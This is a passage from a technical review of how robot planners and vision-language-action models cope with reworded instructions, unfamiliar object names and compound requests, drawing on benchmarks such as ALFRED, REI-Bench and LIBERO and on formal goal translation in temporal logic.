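ALFRED is a benchmark of simulated household tasks in which about three people described each demonstration in their own words. Shinoda, Takezawa and colleagues (2021) used these descriptions in *Improving the Robustness to Variations of Objects and Instructions* to count how many demonstrations a system could reproduce under every wording, some wordings or none.

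Their system, NS-IF, converts each step of the instructions into symbols. A language classifier assigns the step one of eight actions, such as PickupObject, and one of 81 arguments, such as apple. A vision network labels the objects in view, and the system selects the one that best matches the argument. The table compares NS-IF with two end-to-end networks, S2S+PM and MOCA, in rooms absent from training. The last column covers the demonstrations that a system solved under at least one wording and gives the share that it failed under another.

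| Step | System | Every wording | Some wordings | No wording | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | S2S+PM | 42 | 21 | 281 | 33% |
| | MOCA | 155 | 84 | 103 | 35% |
| | NS-IF | 182 | 36 | 122 | 17% |
| | NS-IF, given the correct symbols | 218 | 12 | 113 | 5% |
| Go to a place | S2S+PM | 147 | 99 | 513 | 40% |
| | MOCA | 216 | 307 | 233 | 59% |
| | NS-IF | 168 | 145 | 441 | 46% |
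| | NS-IF, given the correct symbols | 165 | 89 | 502 | 35% |

NS-IF was about half as likely as the other systems to be inconsistent when picking up objects. Its better vision network explains part of its higher overall success, but probably not all of its greater consistency. When Shinoda and colleagues supplied the correct symbols, NS-IF's inconsistency nearly disappeared, so most of it came from errors in translating words into symbols.

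Symbols helped much less with navigation. NS-IF uses its object-matching step only when the robot handles an object. For navigation, it also relies on an encoding of the full instruction, because symbols such as "GotoLocation, countertop" leave out details like "beside the microwave". When Shinoda and colleagues removed the full instruction, accuracy fell. A small set of symbols can remove details the robot needs along with differences in wording that don't matter.

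The extra step can make a planner sensitive to wording. In familiar rooms, S2S+PM succeeded at switching things on or off under every wording in all 29 demonstrations. NS-IF did so in 17 and was inconsistent in the other 12. Its classifier chose the right argument for these switching steps 77% of the time. When given the correct symbols, NS-IF also succeeded in all 29.

### References to earlier conversation

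In conversation, people often refer to objects indirectly, such as by calling a potato mentioned earlier "the heated one". *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tested whether language-model planners can work out such references. Unlike with an ordinary paraphrase, a listener must remember the conversation to know that "put the heated one on the table" means "put the potato on the table".

The researchers started with ALFRED tasks that a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters could complete when paired with SayCan. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a conversation to precede each request, with three levels of vagueness in how objects are mentioned. At the explicit level, the conversation and the request both name the objects. At the mixed level, the conversation names them but the request uses vague references. At the implicit level, every reference is vague except the first mention in the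 conversation. Each level has a complete version of the conversation, a version with confusing names (a Mrs. Rose in a scene with a rose) and a version that also omits some relevant details. This gives nine combinations and 2,700 examples.

The same Llama planner succeeded 57.7% of the time with clear requests and no conversation. Adding the conversation reduced this to 46.9%, even though every object still had its usual name. Success fell to 30.1% at the mixed level and 22.1% at the implicit level. Misleading names and missing details affected success much less than vague references did. Across the basic planners, vague references lowered success by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points.

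The plans show that, with GPT-4o-mini and complete conversations, the planner missed the target object in 7.1% of attempts at the explicit level and 46.2% at the implicit level. The share of attempts in which it identified the object but produced a faulty sequence of actions fell from 47.9% to 29.5%, presumably because it identified the object less often. Even though these planners wrote out their plans, at the implicit level they failed mainly by pursuing the wrong goal, as the VLAs in LIBERO-Para did.

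Jiang and colleagues improved the results by having the language model first rewrite the request clearly, replacing vague references with object names, and then plan from the new version. For Llama with complete conversations, this raised success by 7.2 points at the implicit level and 3.5 at the mixed level. The largest gain, 12.1 points, was at the explicit level, where there were no vague references to resolve. A planner that received only the explicit request, without the conversation, did almost equally well, so part of the benefit seems to come from removing distracting text.

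The study mostly used small models with seven to nine billion parameters, because robots often have limited computing power on board. Larger models may resolve these references much better. Still, the experiment shows that adding a language model to a planner isn't enough to make it cope with different wording.

### Can the controller read the plan?

MobiAgent is a robot system that writes one step at a time in ordinary language and sends it to a version of the VLA π0.5. Its planner, GPT-5.4, must choose each step's action from a list that includes "pick up" and "place in", but can name any object. In *MobiAgent* (October 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues worded four household tasks in three ways and counted the planned steps. They compared the system with RoboClaw, whose planner writes steps freely, and gave both the same language model and starting image.

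| Task | Steps in MobiAgent's three plans | Steps in RoboClaw's three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Throw away three cans | 12, 12, 12 | 6, 12, 3 |
| Stack two storage boxes | 10, 9, 10 | 4, 2, 2 |
| Fetch two beers and close the fridge | 7, 7, 10 | 5, 4, 4 |

The gap between the longest and shortest plan averaged 1.00 steps for MobiAgent and 3.25 for RoboClaw. However, the number of steps is a poor guide to whether a plan is right. RoboClaw's three plans for the cans all throw away all three cans, but they have 3, 6 and 12 steps because they divide the work for each can into one, two or four parts.

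MobiAgent's more consistent plans contain problems that the count doesn't capture. In the two seven-step plans for the beer task, the robot picks up a single "bottle of beer" or "beer bottle", although the request was for two. Liu and colleagues describe the extra steps in the ten-step plan as redundant, but it is the only plan that explicitly includes fetching a second bottle. In the nine-step plan for the storage boxes, the robot picks up the second box while still holding the first, although each box is too large for one gripper. MobiAgent replans after every step, so it might correct some of these errors while carrying out the task.

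A good plan can still fail if the controller can't handle its wording. When one request called the trash can a "kitchen bin", MobiAgent's plan changed to "place soda can in kitchen bin". Its controller had learned this task from demonstrations labelled "place can of soda in trash can". Liu and colleagues argue that the short, fixed format keeps such steps close to the training data, but the format fixes only the action, so the noun can still change. Watts and Cui found that a single new noun could make another version of π0.5 fail, so "kitchen bin" could cause a failure here too. The three-wordings test evaluated the plans without running them on a robot.

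SayCan avoids this problem by fixing the object names as well as the actions. This requires a long list, with 551 skills for just 17 objects, and a new object needs new entries. MobiAgent avoids such a list by leaving object names open, but its controller then has to handle whatever name the planner uses. This is one reason to train controllers on varied wordings.

### Training a network to imitate a planner

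Another approach uses an explicit planner only during training. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (November 2026) used a planner to generate demonstrations of a simulated scavenger hunt. The robot searches several rooms for a hint indicating whether to go to a circle, a square or a triangle on the floor. It fails if it hits a wall, chooses the wrong marker or guesses before finding the hint.

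They trained one network to predict which of the planner's actions the robot should be carrying out, and another to control the robot's movement. For the version with spoken-style hints, Claude Opus wrote the 100 wordings for each marker in the training data. The system succeeded more than 90% of the time, and almost as often when the hints used new wordings of the same sort. With deliberately vague hints, such as one describing a marker "that looks like a capital A without the crossbar", it still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

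A robot that found the hint but chose a marker at random would be right a third of the time. The networks did better, so they had learned something about what the vague descriptions meant. The success rates are rough because each comes from 50 attempts and the researchers trained the system only once.

The planner may have had little to do with this robustness to wording. Training on 100 wordings for each marker is an obvious alternative explanation, and the study didn't test a version trained on just one wording per marker. Networks trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation succeeded at most 5% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the planner helped with rewording, because one of them nearly always found the hint and then failed to act on it, even when the hint was a picture instead of a sentence.

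### Comparing explicit planners with VLAs

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared an explicit planner with VLAs on a physical robot arm. Their system, ARCHITECT, uses a language model to write a program that calls separate tools for finding, grasping and moving objects. They gave it eight tasks, ten attempts at each, and reworded the instruction for every attempt. They report that the VLAs, π0 and π0.5, performed inconsistently across wordings, while ARCHITECT did not.

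The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the objects also moved between attempts and the main results don't include success rates for individual phrases. ARCHITECT had also received up to five rounds of corrections from an expert before the test. Writing out a program is not enough to make a robot reliable. Code as Policies, an older system that writes programs without expert corrections, never exceeded 60% on any task, and ARCHITECT reached 70% on putting a block in a basket, where π0.5 reached 100%.

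SayCan's single-skill test and the ALFRED results are stronger evidence that explicit goals help. In both, explicit goals helped most when the system translated the words into the right symbol and acted on that symbol instead of the original words. But a single translation error can determine everything the robot does afterwards. The robot that builds the stack upside down does exactly what its written goal requires, so a program that checks the final state against that goal will report success.

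People can inspect a written goal before the robot moves, but automatic checks are a poor substitute. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran complete problem files through a series of automatic checks in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. Each file had to be valid PDDL and use the domain's predicates correctly, a planning program had to find a plan, and a separate program had to confirm that the plan worked. A language model then compared the file with the original description. If any check failed, the translator received the error and tried again, up to three attempts in total.

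Files that passed every check still often differed from the reference problem. Some differences may be harmless, because one of the comparisons requires the same list of facts and can reject an equivalent goal. But the first four checks don't use the English description, so they can't detect a well-formed goal with the wrong meaning. Only the language model could do that, and in the main experiments it was GPT-4.1-mini, which had also written the file. A model that misinterprets a sentence when translating it may well do so again when checking the result. Additional runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern, in which files passed the checks at a high rate but matched the intended problem less reliably.

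## What happens when an instruction names an unfamiliar kind of object?

A planner has to connect each noun in the instruction with something in view, whether or not it writes out its goal. This can go wrong in four cases, which researchers often report together as "unseen objects". The table describes them for a robot trained on one stove, one drawer and one mug, always called by those names.

| Case | Example | What the robot must know about language | About appearance | About grasping |
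|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word for a trained object | "Hob" for the trained stove | A hob is a stove | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| More general word for a trained object | "Container" for the trained drawer | A drawer is a kind of container | Which objects in view are containers | Nothing new, if it chooses the drawer |
| Trained word for a new-looking object | "Mug" for a square steel mug | Nothing new | A square steel object can be a mug | A grip that suits this mug |
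| New word for a new object | "Whisk" for a whisk | What "whisk" means | What a whisk looks like | How to hold a whisk |

A robot that obeys "turn on the stove" but not "turn on the hob" has a problem with language, because it can already see and operate that stove. The cause is harder to identify when a robot fails to pick up an unfamiliar object, such as a whisk. The robot may not connect the word "whisk" with any object, or it may reach for the whisk and lose its grip on the thin handle.

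Studies also define unfamiliar objects differently. *π0.5* (2025), the technical report on the VLA of that name, counts a new mug as in-distribution if the training data contained other mugs. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on a family of VLAs from Google DeepMind, treats a new mug of a different shape as a test of action generalisation, along with objects in new positions. Two success rates for "unseen objects" may therefore measure different abilities.

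### New words for trained objects

An early experiment, in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), tested new nouns and new verbs separately. Its system, LOReL, is built around a classifier that compares images from before and after a movement and estimates whether the change fulfils the instruction. The robot uses a learned video model to predict the outcomes of many possible movements, then makes the one whose outcome the classifier rates highest.

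Nair and colleagues trained LOReL on 50,000 episodes of random movement at a simulated table with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. A program labelled the episodes with 2,311 different instructions. A frozen pretrained language model converted each instruction into numbers for the classifier. For comparison, they trained the same design without the pretrained language model, so it learned language only from the labels. The table shows success rates on six tasks.

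| Instruction | Example | LOReL | Without the pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | move black mug right | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | rotate faucet left | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | move dark cup right | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | shut cabinet | 47% | 17% |
| Volunteers' own wording | Spin nozzle left | 46% | 21% |

New nouns seem to lower performance very little here, but the right-hand column suggests this has little to do with understanding them. The version without pretraining lost only one point, although nothing in its training could have taught it what "cup" means. It didn't need the noun, because the verb and the direction are enough to tell the six tasks apart. When both the noun and the verb were new, the version without pretraining lost 23 points and LOReL lost 9, which is better evidence that a pretrained language model helps with unfamiliar words.

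LIBERO-Para and the single-edit tests by Watts and Cui showed that VLAs far more capable than LOReL lose much more performance than it does when an object gets a new name. In LIBERO-Goal, the nouns identify the task and the verbs are redundant, which is the reverse of LOReL's test. Part of the apparent difference between nouns and verbs may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

### Comparing the cases within one system

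*Language-Conditioned Path Planning* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports results for all four cases, or close equivalents, on a single system called LACO. LACO helps a robot arm plan a path when it may touch some objects but not others. It takes a camera image, a possible arm position and the names of the objects the arm may touch, and predicts whether the arm would collide with anything else. If the prompt is "pringles", the arm may touch the Pringles can but not the mustard bottle.

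LACO processes both the picture and the words with CLIP, a model pretrained on a large collection of images and text. Xie and colleagues kept CLIP frozen and trained a small network on top of it, using simulated scenes with eight kinds of object, such as caps, bottles and laptops. They left five other kinds out of training, including mugs and baskets. The accuracies below are for prompts that name one object.

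| Case | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained word, trained object | hat | 78.9% |
| New word, trained object | beanie | 63.9% |
| General description, trained object | head-covering accessory | 71.4% |
| Trained word, new object of a trained kind | a different hat | 70.6% |
| New word, new kind of object | a mug | 54.7% |

LACO's accuracy fell by 15.0 points when only the word was new and by 8.3 when only the object looked new. The sum, 23.3, is close to the 24.2 points it lost when both were new, as would be expected if language and appearance were separate difficulties whose effects add up. However, the near match could be a coincidence, because LACO gives yes-or-no answers and random guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 54.7% had little room to fall further.

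Surprisingly, "head-covering accessory" worked better than "beanie". Xie and colleagues suggest that a longer description contains more useful keywords, while a short word may be ambiguous, as "cap" can mean a hat or a bottle top. This could also explain why short, vague words such as "thing" and "drink" did badly in Watts and Cui's tests.

These figures measure collision prediction, not grasping. They still show that a web-trained component isn't enough to make a system recognise new kinds of object. CLIP had very probably processed many pictures of mugs, but the small network that used its output was trained on only eight kinds of object.

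### Three ways to connect a new name with an object

RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, relies on word meanings from a pretrained vision-language model, which links the word "whisk" with the look of a whisk before it has any robot training. Google DeepMind trained the model further on a mixture of web data and robot demonstrations, with the movements encoded as if they were words. The demonstrations can teach the model to move the gripper towards whatever part of the image matches the noun in the instruction. If it learns this as a general rule, it can reach for a whisk even if none of the demonstrations involved one.

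The network may not learn the rule, because it can also match its demonstrations by learning which sentence goes with which movement. Robot training can weaken the link between the word and the picture, which is one reason to keep web data in the mixture. Captioned pictures don't contain gripper movements, so they can't directly teach a robot how to hold a whisk.

MOO, a Google system from the same year, passes the noun to a separate program called an open-vocabulary detector, which searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. An ordinary detector can only choose from a fixed list of labels. Given "pick up the whisk", MOO's detector looks for the region that best matches "whisk", and MOO marks its centre on the image. The controller receives the marked image and the verb, but not the word "whisk".

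MOO's controller therefore doesn't have to interpret unfamiliar nouns, and a person can check that the mark is on the right object before the robot moves. But if the detector marks the wrong object, the robot will reach for it. Even when the mark is correct, the controller has to grip a shape it may never have handled.

Systems that translate instructions into formal goals face a different obstacle, because the translator may have no symbol for the new object. Hsiung, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL*, avoided this with placeholders. A lifted formula in linear temporal logic has variables where the object names would normally be. For "Put the cylinder in the box, then put the box in the bedroom", the method works as follows:

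1. A neural network identifies the type of task, which Hsiung and colleagues call "ship", and copies the names from the sentence. The result is ship(cylinder, box, bedroom).
2. The system looks up the template for this type of task. With F for "eventually", it is F(in(x, y) ∧ F(in(x, y) ∧ at(y, z))), which means that x should at some point be in y, and that y should then be at z with x still inside.
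3. It replaces x, y and z with the three names.
4. A separate grounding function connects each name with an object in the robot's surroundings.

With the placeholder method, which copies object names from the instruction into the formula, replacing "cylinder" with "whisk" changes only the copied name. A translator that writes the whole formula directly may need a ready-made symbol for each combination of objects, such as "ball_in_small_bucket", and it can't produce a symbol missing from its vocabulary. When Hsiung and colleagues tested manipulation commands with unseen vocabulary, the placeholder method wrote the correct formula more than 60% of the time, while direct translation failed. The placeholder method's formulas always had the right structure, and its errors came from copying the wrong words, from a grammar program that sometimes labeled the verb "pickup" as a noun, and from ambiguous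 names. The test commands followed fixed sentence patterns, though, so the names were mostly what was new.

Placeholders solve only the language part of the problem. The formula for ship(whisk, box, bedroom) is a correct translation even if the robot can't identify the whisk. Hsiung and colleagues assume that the grounding function identifies the correct object.

A more recent system combines inherited word meanings with help from another model. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence that can receive a picture of its goal as well as an instruction. An image generator with 14 billion parameters, pretrained on web data, takes the current camera images and the next step in words, then draws what the scene should look like once the robot has done that step. The system makes a new picture whenever the step changes, or after four seconds. Unlike MOO's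 mark, which shows only where the object is, this picture can also show how the gripper should hold it.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 with unusual references to objects, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". The model did about as well as the company's earlier models on ordinary instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but much better on the unusual ones, and the generated pictures improved its results further. Because the unusual instructions also included "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", which requires comparing sizes and locations, the overall result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from understanding general or functional words.

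### Choosing the object and handling it

When an instruction names an unfamiliar object, a robot can fail by choosing the wrong object or by failing to handle the right one. Its success rate is the share of attempts in which it chooses the named object, multiplied by the share of those attempts that it then completes. Suppose one robot chooses correctly in 60% of attempts and completes 90% of those, while another chooses correctly in 90% and completes 60% of those. Both succeed 54% of the time, but the first mainly needs to get better at recognising objects and the second at handling them.

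Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in mock homes absent from the training data. The robot had to pick up a named item from a kitchen counter and put it in a drawer or the sink. The researchers recorded how often it selected the right item and how often it also put the item in the right place, separately for new examples of trained categories and for categories missing from the training data.

The researchers repeated the test with models trained on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of training samples the same. With more locations, the robots got better at choosing the right item and completing the task. They improved faster on trained categories of objects, but also improved on new ones. *π0.5* suggests this is because each new home brings new household items, which makes the model more robust to objects in general.

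INT-ACT, a 2025 benchmark, also separates reaching for the right object from completing the task. The gap between the two can be large even when the object is familiar. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 new goals in LIBERO scenes, it completed the task in fewer than half of the attempts in which it touched the right object. Some of those touches may have been accidental, which would make its handling look worse than it was. But in about four fifths of its failures, it never touched the right object, so choosing the object was the larger problem. Choosing was also the main difficulty for π0 in Watts and Cui's tests, where better wording removed most of the disadvantage of tasks with new nouns.

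Results for a newer model suggest that handling the object can be the larger problem in other tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page gives average progress scores, where 1 means full completion. The model scored 0.83 under conditions like those in training, 0.81 with visual changes, 0.76 with changed instructions and 0.54 in tests of action generalisation. The drop in the action tests was about four times the drop with changed instructions. If action generalisation means the same as in the first Gemini Robotics report, those tests include trained objects in new positions as well as objects with new shapes or physical properties, so the score doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the objects themselves.

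*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on the same model, describes a humanoid robot that grasped novel objects and put them into containers that were not in its training data. It used different grips for different objects. These are individual examples reported without success rates, so they show that such grasps are possible but not how reliable they are.

### Does web-scale pretraining solve the problem?

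The web contains names and pictures of far more objects than anyone could include in robot demonstrations, so training on web data might help a robot handle unfamiliar objects. Physical Intelligence tested this by leaving web data out of π0.5's training mixture, removing image captions, questions about images, and pictures with boxes marking named objects. Without these data, the robot did significantly worse with object categories missing from the robot data. Its performance on ordinary household tasks, such as putting dishes in the sink, did not change significantly.

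So web data helped where one would expect. Leaving out recordings from other robots also made the model worse with both familiar and unfamiliar categories. The version without web data in its training mixture had still started from a pretrained vision-language model, so its worse performance suggests that a robot can forget some of what the pretrained model had learned if it stops training on web data. The extra data may also have taught it new object names.

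*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a VLA built on the same web-trained vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. In the ordinary way, a new network for generating movements learned from images and instructions together from the start. In the other, this network first learned to predict movements from images alone, and the instructions came later. In the simulated test, the robot had to pick up objects and place them in containers. The layout, camera angle and instruction all varied, so the robot couldn't infer its task from a familiar scene. The table gives success rates in percent.

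| Model | Trained objects | New objects | New containers | New objects in new surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84 | 70 | 86 | 50 |
| Xu and colleagues' model, ordinary training | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| Xu and colleagues' model, movements first | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

With new objects, the model lost 32 points after ordinary training but only 14 after the two-stage method. Both versions had inherited the same knowledge from the web, so most of the difference must come from how the rest of the robot learned to use it. π0.5 also lost 14 points. It did no worse with new containers than with trained objects, perhaps partly because a robot can drop something into a container without grasping the container. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model with ordinary training lost 22 points with new containers.

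A familiar object can be harder for a robot than a new one. Xu and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a part of LIBERO-PRO that keeps the scene and changes which object the instruction names. It succeeded in at most 1% of attempts in each suite, compared with 70% for the new objects in the pick-and-place test. The likely reason is that LIBERO's fixed scenes allow a vision shortcut, in which the robot learns to act on what it sees and ignore the instruction, while the varied pick-and-place scenes don't. The LIBERO-PRO tasks may also require unfamiliar movements, but they aren't impossible, since Xu and colleagues' own model reached 62% on one suite.

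The variety of the robot data also matters. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of its robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random fifth. They tested both on short tasks for which they had collected no demonstrations. The full set of these tasks included scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. The version without the most diverse data did substantially worse.

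Even with this variety, π0.7 does worse on new tasks. Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data and 60% to 80% of the time on new ones. The second range also includes trained tasks on a robot that had never done them, so it doesn't measure unfamiliar objects alone.

They also point out that it is hard to tell whether a task is new when the data set is so large. For example, they collected no robot demonstrations of loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appear in their videos of people and in data from other groups. The data may also include a related skill under a different label. "Unseen" can therefore mean only that the researchers didn't deliberately collect data for the task. This is a much weaker claim than in LACO's test, where Xie and colleagues held back whole categories of object.

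Developers don't present the problem as solved. Google DeepMind's July 2026 model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists a limited ability to generalise to out-of-distribution tasks among the known limitations of a smaller model that runs on the robot itself. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a larger model released at the same time. In one example, a humanoid robot puts a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The announcement gives no success rates for unfamiliar kinds of object, so it can't show whether the larger model overcomes this limitation.

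### When a general word fits several objects

A robot can recognise every object in view and still not know which one a person means. If there is a bowl and a wine bottle on the table, "put a container on the stove" has two correct outcomes. Its goal predicate is

∃x (Container(x) ∧ On(x, stove))

which is true as soon as any container is on the stove. "Put the container on the stove" instead suggests that the speaker has a particular container in mind, without saying which. The robot then has to rely on the conversation or the situation, or ask which object the person means.

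LOReL's design allows for requests with several correct outcomes. Nair and colleagues give the example of "pick up the marker" when there is a blue marker and a green one. A goal picture would have to show one of them, but a classifier can accept either. A planning program can do the same with the formula above, and it will typically choose whichever container makes the plan easiest to carry out. That may be the wine bottle, which satisfies the request but might surprise the person who made it.

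It is easy to score tests of general words too harshly or too leniently. If k objects fit the word but the tester accepts only one, a robot that understands the word but has no other clue will choose correctly in only 1/k of its attempts on average. If the tester accepts any of the m suitable objects among the n on the table, a robot that ignores the noun and picks at random will be right in m/n of its attempts on average. With two containers among five objects, that is 40%, so a success rate of 50% would be weak evidence of understanding.

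A robot can also pass a test by repeating what it did in training, without understanding the whole instruction. In LIBERO-Goal's demonstrations, the robot puts the bowl on the stove but never the wine bottle. Given LIBERO-Para's "Place the container on the cooktop", a robot that recognises "cooktop" but not "container" could choose the bowl out of habit and pass. A better test would offer several objects that the robot was trained to put on the stove equally often, only some of which are containers.

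Other words have more than one meaning. In Hsiung and colleagues' data, "orange" could mean a fruit or a colour, and "bag" could mean a container for objects or something that holds other containers. These words sometimes led to incomplete formulas even when the system had copied the right names from the sentence. Grammar can resolve some of these cases, since "orange" is a noun in "pick up the orange" and an adjective in "pick up the orange ball".

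Functional descriptions are less clear-cut because people may disagree about what fits them. Most people would probably choose the spoon as the object for eating soup, but they would normally use a bowl too. If both are on the table, the tester has to decide before the trial whether the bowl counts, or the robot's score will depend on who is judging.

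## What happens when one instruction contains several requests?

A robot can interpret every word of an instruction correctly and still get the instruction wrong, because the meaning also depends on how the parts fit together. "Turn on the stove before you put the bowl on it" and "put the bowl on the stove before you turn it on" use nearly the same words but specify opposite orders. The table sorts compound requests into six structures, which people often mix in one sentence. In the formulas, F means "eventually", G means "always", U means "until", and ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

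| Structure | Example | Formula | Can the final state show success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Put the bowl on the stove and shut the drawer | F(b ∧ d) | Yes |
| Order | Turn on the stove before you put the bowl on it | F b ∧ (¬b U s) | No |
| Condition | If the coffee is hot, bring me a cup | h → F c | Only if the tester knows whether the coffee was hot |
| Prohibition | Put the bowl on the stove, but never open the drawer | F b ∧ G ¬o | No, because the robot may have opened the drawer and shut it again |
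| Repetition | Go and check the oven at least twice | F(v ∧ F(¬v ∧ F v)) | No |
| Quantity | Put all the mugs in the sink | F(m₁ ∧ m₂ ∧ … ∧ mₙ) | Yes, once the tester has settled which objects are mugs |

LIBERO checks only the final state, so it can't test the requests marked "No". A planner's notation can also limit which requests it can represent. Wang, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics*, trained a translator on pairs of commands and robot movements, without human-written formulas. It carried out about 80% of commands, but its version of the logic had no "not", so it couldn't directly express a prohibition.

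### Translating an ordering constraint

To translate the stove request from the table into linear temporal logic (LTL), suppose that at the start the stove is off and the bowl is on the counter. Let s mean "the stove is on" and b mean "the bowl is on the stove". The translation has three steps:

1. The bowl has to get onto the stove at some point, which is F b.
2. The bowl must stay off the stove until the stove is on, which is ¬b U s. In general, p U q means that q becomes true at some point and that p holds at every moment before then.
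3. The request requires both, so the full formula is F b ∧ (¬b U s).

If the robot turns on the stove and then places the bowl, both halves are true. If it places the bowl first, b is true while s is still false, so the second half fails.

Small mistakes in the formula change what the robot does. The table assumes a planning program that looks for the shortest plan and stops as soon as the formula is satisfied.

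| Formula | Mistake | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| F b ∧ (¬b U s) | None | Turns on the stove, then puts the bowl on it |
| F s ∧ F b | No ordering | Does both, in either order |
| F b ∧ (¬s U b) | s and b swapped | Puts the bowl on the cold stove and stops |
| F b ∧ ¬(b U s) | "Not" outside the bracket | Puts the bowl on the cold stove and stops |
| ¬b U s | No goal for the bowl | Turns on the stove and stops |
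| G b ∧ (¬b U s) | "Always" instead of "eventually" | Nothing, because no plan can satisfy the formula |

The misplaced "not" is easy to overlook, but it leaves the constraint with no effect. At the start, the bowl isn't on the stove and the stove isn't on, so b U s is already false, and its negation is true whatever the robot does next.

A missing goal can also look harmless. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (Pan, Chou and Berenson, 2023) translates "empty the mug before stacking" as "don't stack until the mug is empty". A robot could satisfy this by emptying the mug and never stacking it. That is fine if the instruction only sets the order, but not if the person also wants the mug stacked.

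Some formulas that work for navigation fail for other tasks. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 15 patterns for navigation commands, including F(p₁ ∧ F p₂) for "visit p₁, then p₂". This pattern works for places because a robot that goes to p₂ first must still visit p₁ and then return to p₂. The same pattern doesn't enforce the order in F(s ∧ F b), where s means the stove is on and b means the bowl is on the stove. If the robot puts the bowl on the cold stove and then turns the stove on, both conditions hold at that moment, so the formula is true.

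### New combinations of known parts

Nobody can train a robot on every compound request, so it needs compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Someone who knows "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" can understand "jump twice" the first time they hear it.

Lake and Baroni (2018) tested neural networks for this ability in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their data set, SCAN, contains about 20,000 commands from a small artificial grammar, such as "jump twice and walk left", and the network has to translate each one into a series of actions. When they held out a random sample of commands for testing, the networks got more than 99% right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on many combinations of the other verbs. These networks got about 1% right at best when tested on combinations with "jump".

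The random test is easier because most of its commands are similar to ones in the training data. A network that hasn't seen "jump twice" can still learn from "jump thrice" and "jump twice and walk". If the training data leaves out every combination with "jump", the network must learn what "twice" means with any verb.

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis et al., 2020) extended the idea to a simple visual world. In its data set, gSCAN, a simulated agent on a grid follows commands such as "walk to the small red circle". The baseline network got about 98% of randomly held-out examples right. When the target was a red square, it got only about a quarter right, although its training had included other red targets and squares of other colours. It never succeeded when the target lay to the south-west, the one direction missing from training. The networks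 in both studies were small and had no pretraining on web text, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models. The distinction between randomly held-out examples and held-out combinations still applies to tests of current robots.

### Misunderstanding or accumulated error?

Longer requests also give a robot more chances to make a mistake in execution. If it completes each of five steps 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). So a robot that understands a five-part request perfectly may still fail about four times in ten. A falling success rate is evidence of misunderstanding only if it falls faster than this calculation predicts, or if the researchers have some other way to separate misunderstanding from execution errors.

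In *Deep compositional robotic planners that follow natural language commands*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) trained a small neural network for each word and connected the networks in a tree that matches the grammar of the command. This lets the system distinguish "grab the black toy from the box" from "grab the toy from the black box". The tree guides a search program that explores possible movements in a simulated room, and it also estimates when the robot has carried out the command.

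For comparison, Kuo and colleagues gave the same search program an oracle, a hand-written test that always correctly detects whether the robot has fulfilled the command. They also tested the word networks without the tree. The table gives success rates in percent. A concept is a word for an action, an object, a colour, a spatial relation or something similar.

| Command | Word networks in a tree | Word networks without a tree | Oracle |
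|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 72 | 61 | 64 |
| Five or six concepts | 50 | 36 | 49 |
| One sentence | 58 | 40 | 52 |
| Two sentences | 33 | 12 | 25 |
| Three sentences | 10 | 6 | 12 |

According to the main text, the training commands had at most four concepts, although the results caption suggests only two. Either way, commands with five or six concepts were longer than any in training. The tree system's score fell by 22 points on them, but the score of the oracle, which makes no interpretation errors, also fell by 15. Most of the drop may therefore come from the tasks being physically harder. The tree system can beat the oracle because it also guides the search, while the oracle only recognises success.

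The oracle's results for several sentences fit the multiplication rule well. It succeeded 52% of the time with one sentence, which predicts 27% for two and 14% for three, and the actual rates were 25% and 12%. The tree system matched the predicted 34% for two sentences but succeeded only 10% of the time with three, where the rule predicts 20%. It may have begun to misinterpret the longest sequences. The fixed search limit could also have contributed, since longer tasks need more exploration.

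In *DeComplex*, Pramanick, Barua and Sarkar (2020) studied instructions whose parts depend on one another. In "Bring me a pen, if you find one on the table", the robot has to check the condition first, even though it comes last. In "Turn on the tv. If you cannot, bring me the remote", the second task depends on the task in the previous sentence. Their system finds the tasks and labels each one as a condition, something to do if the condition holds or fails, or an ordinary step. It then arranges the tasks in a tree with a branch for each outcome.

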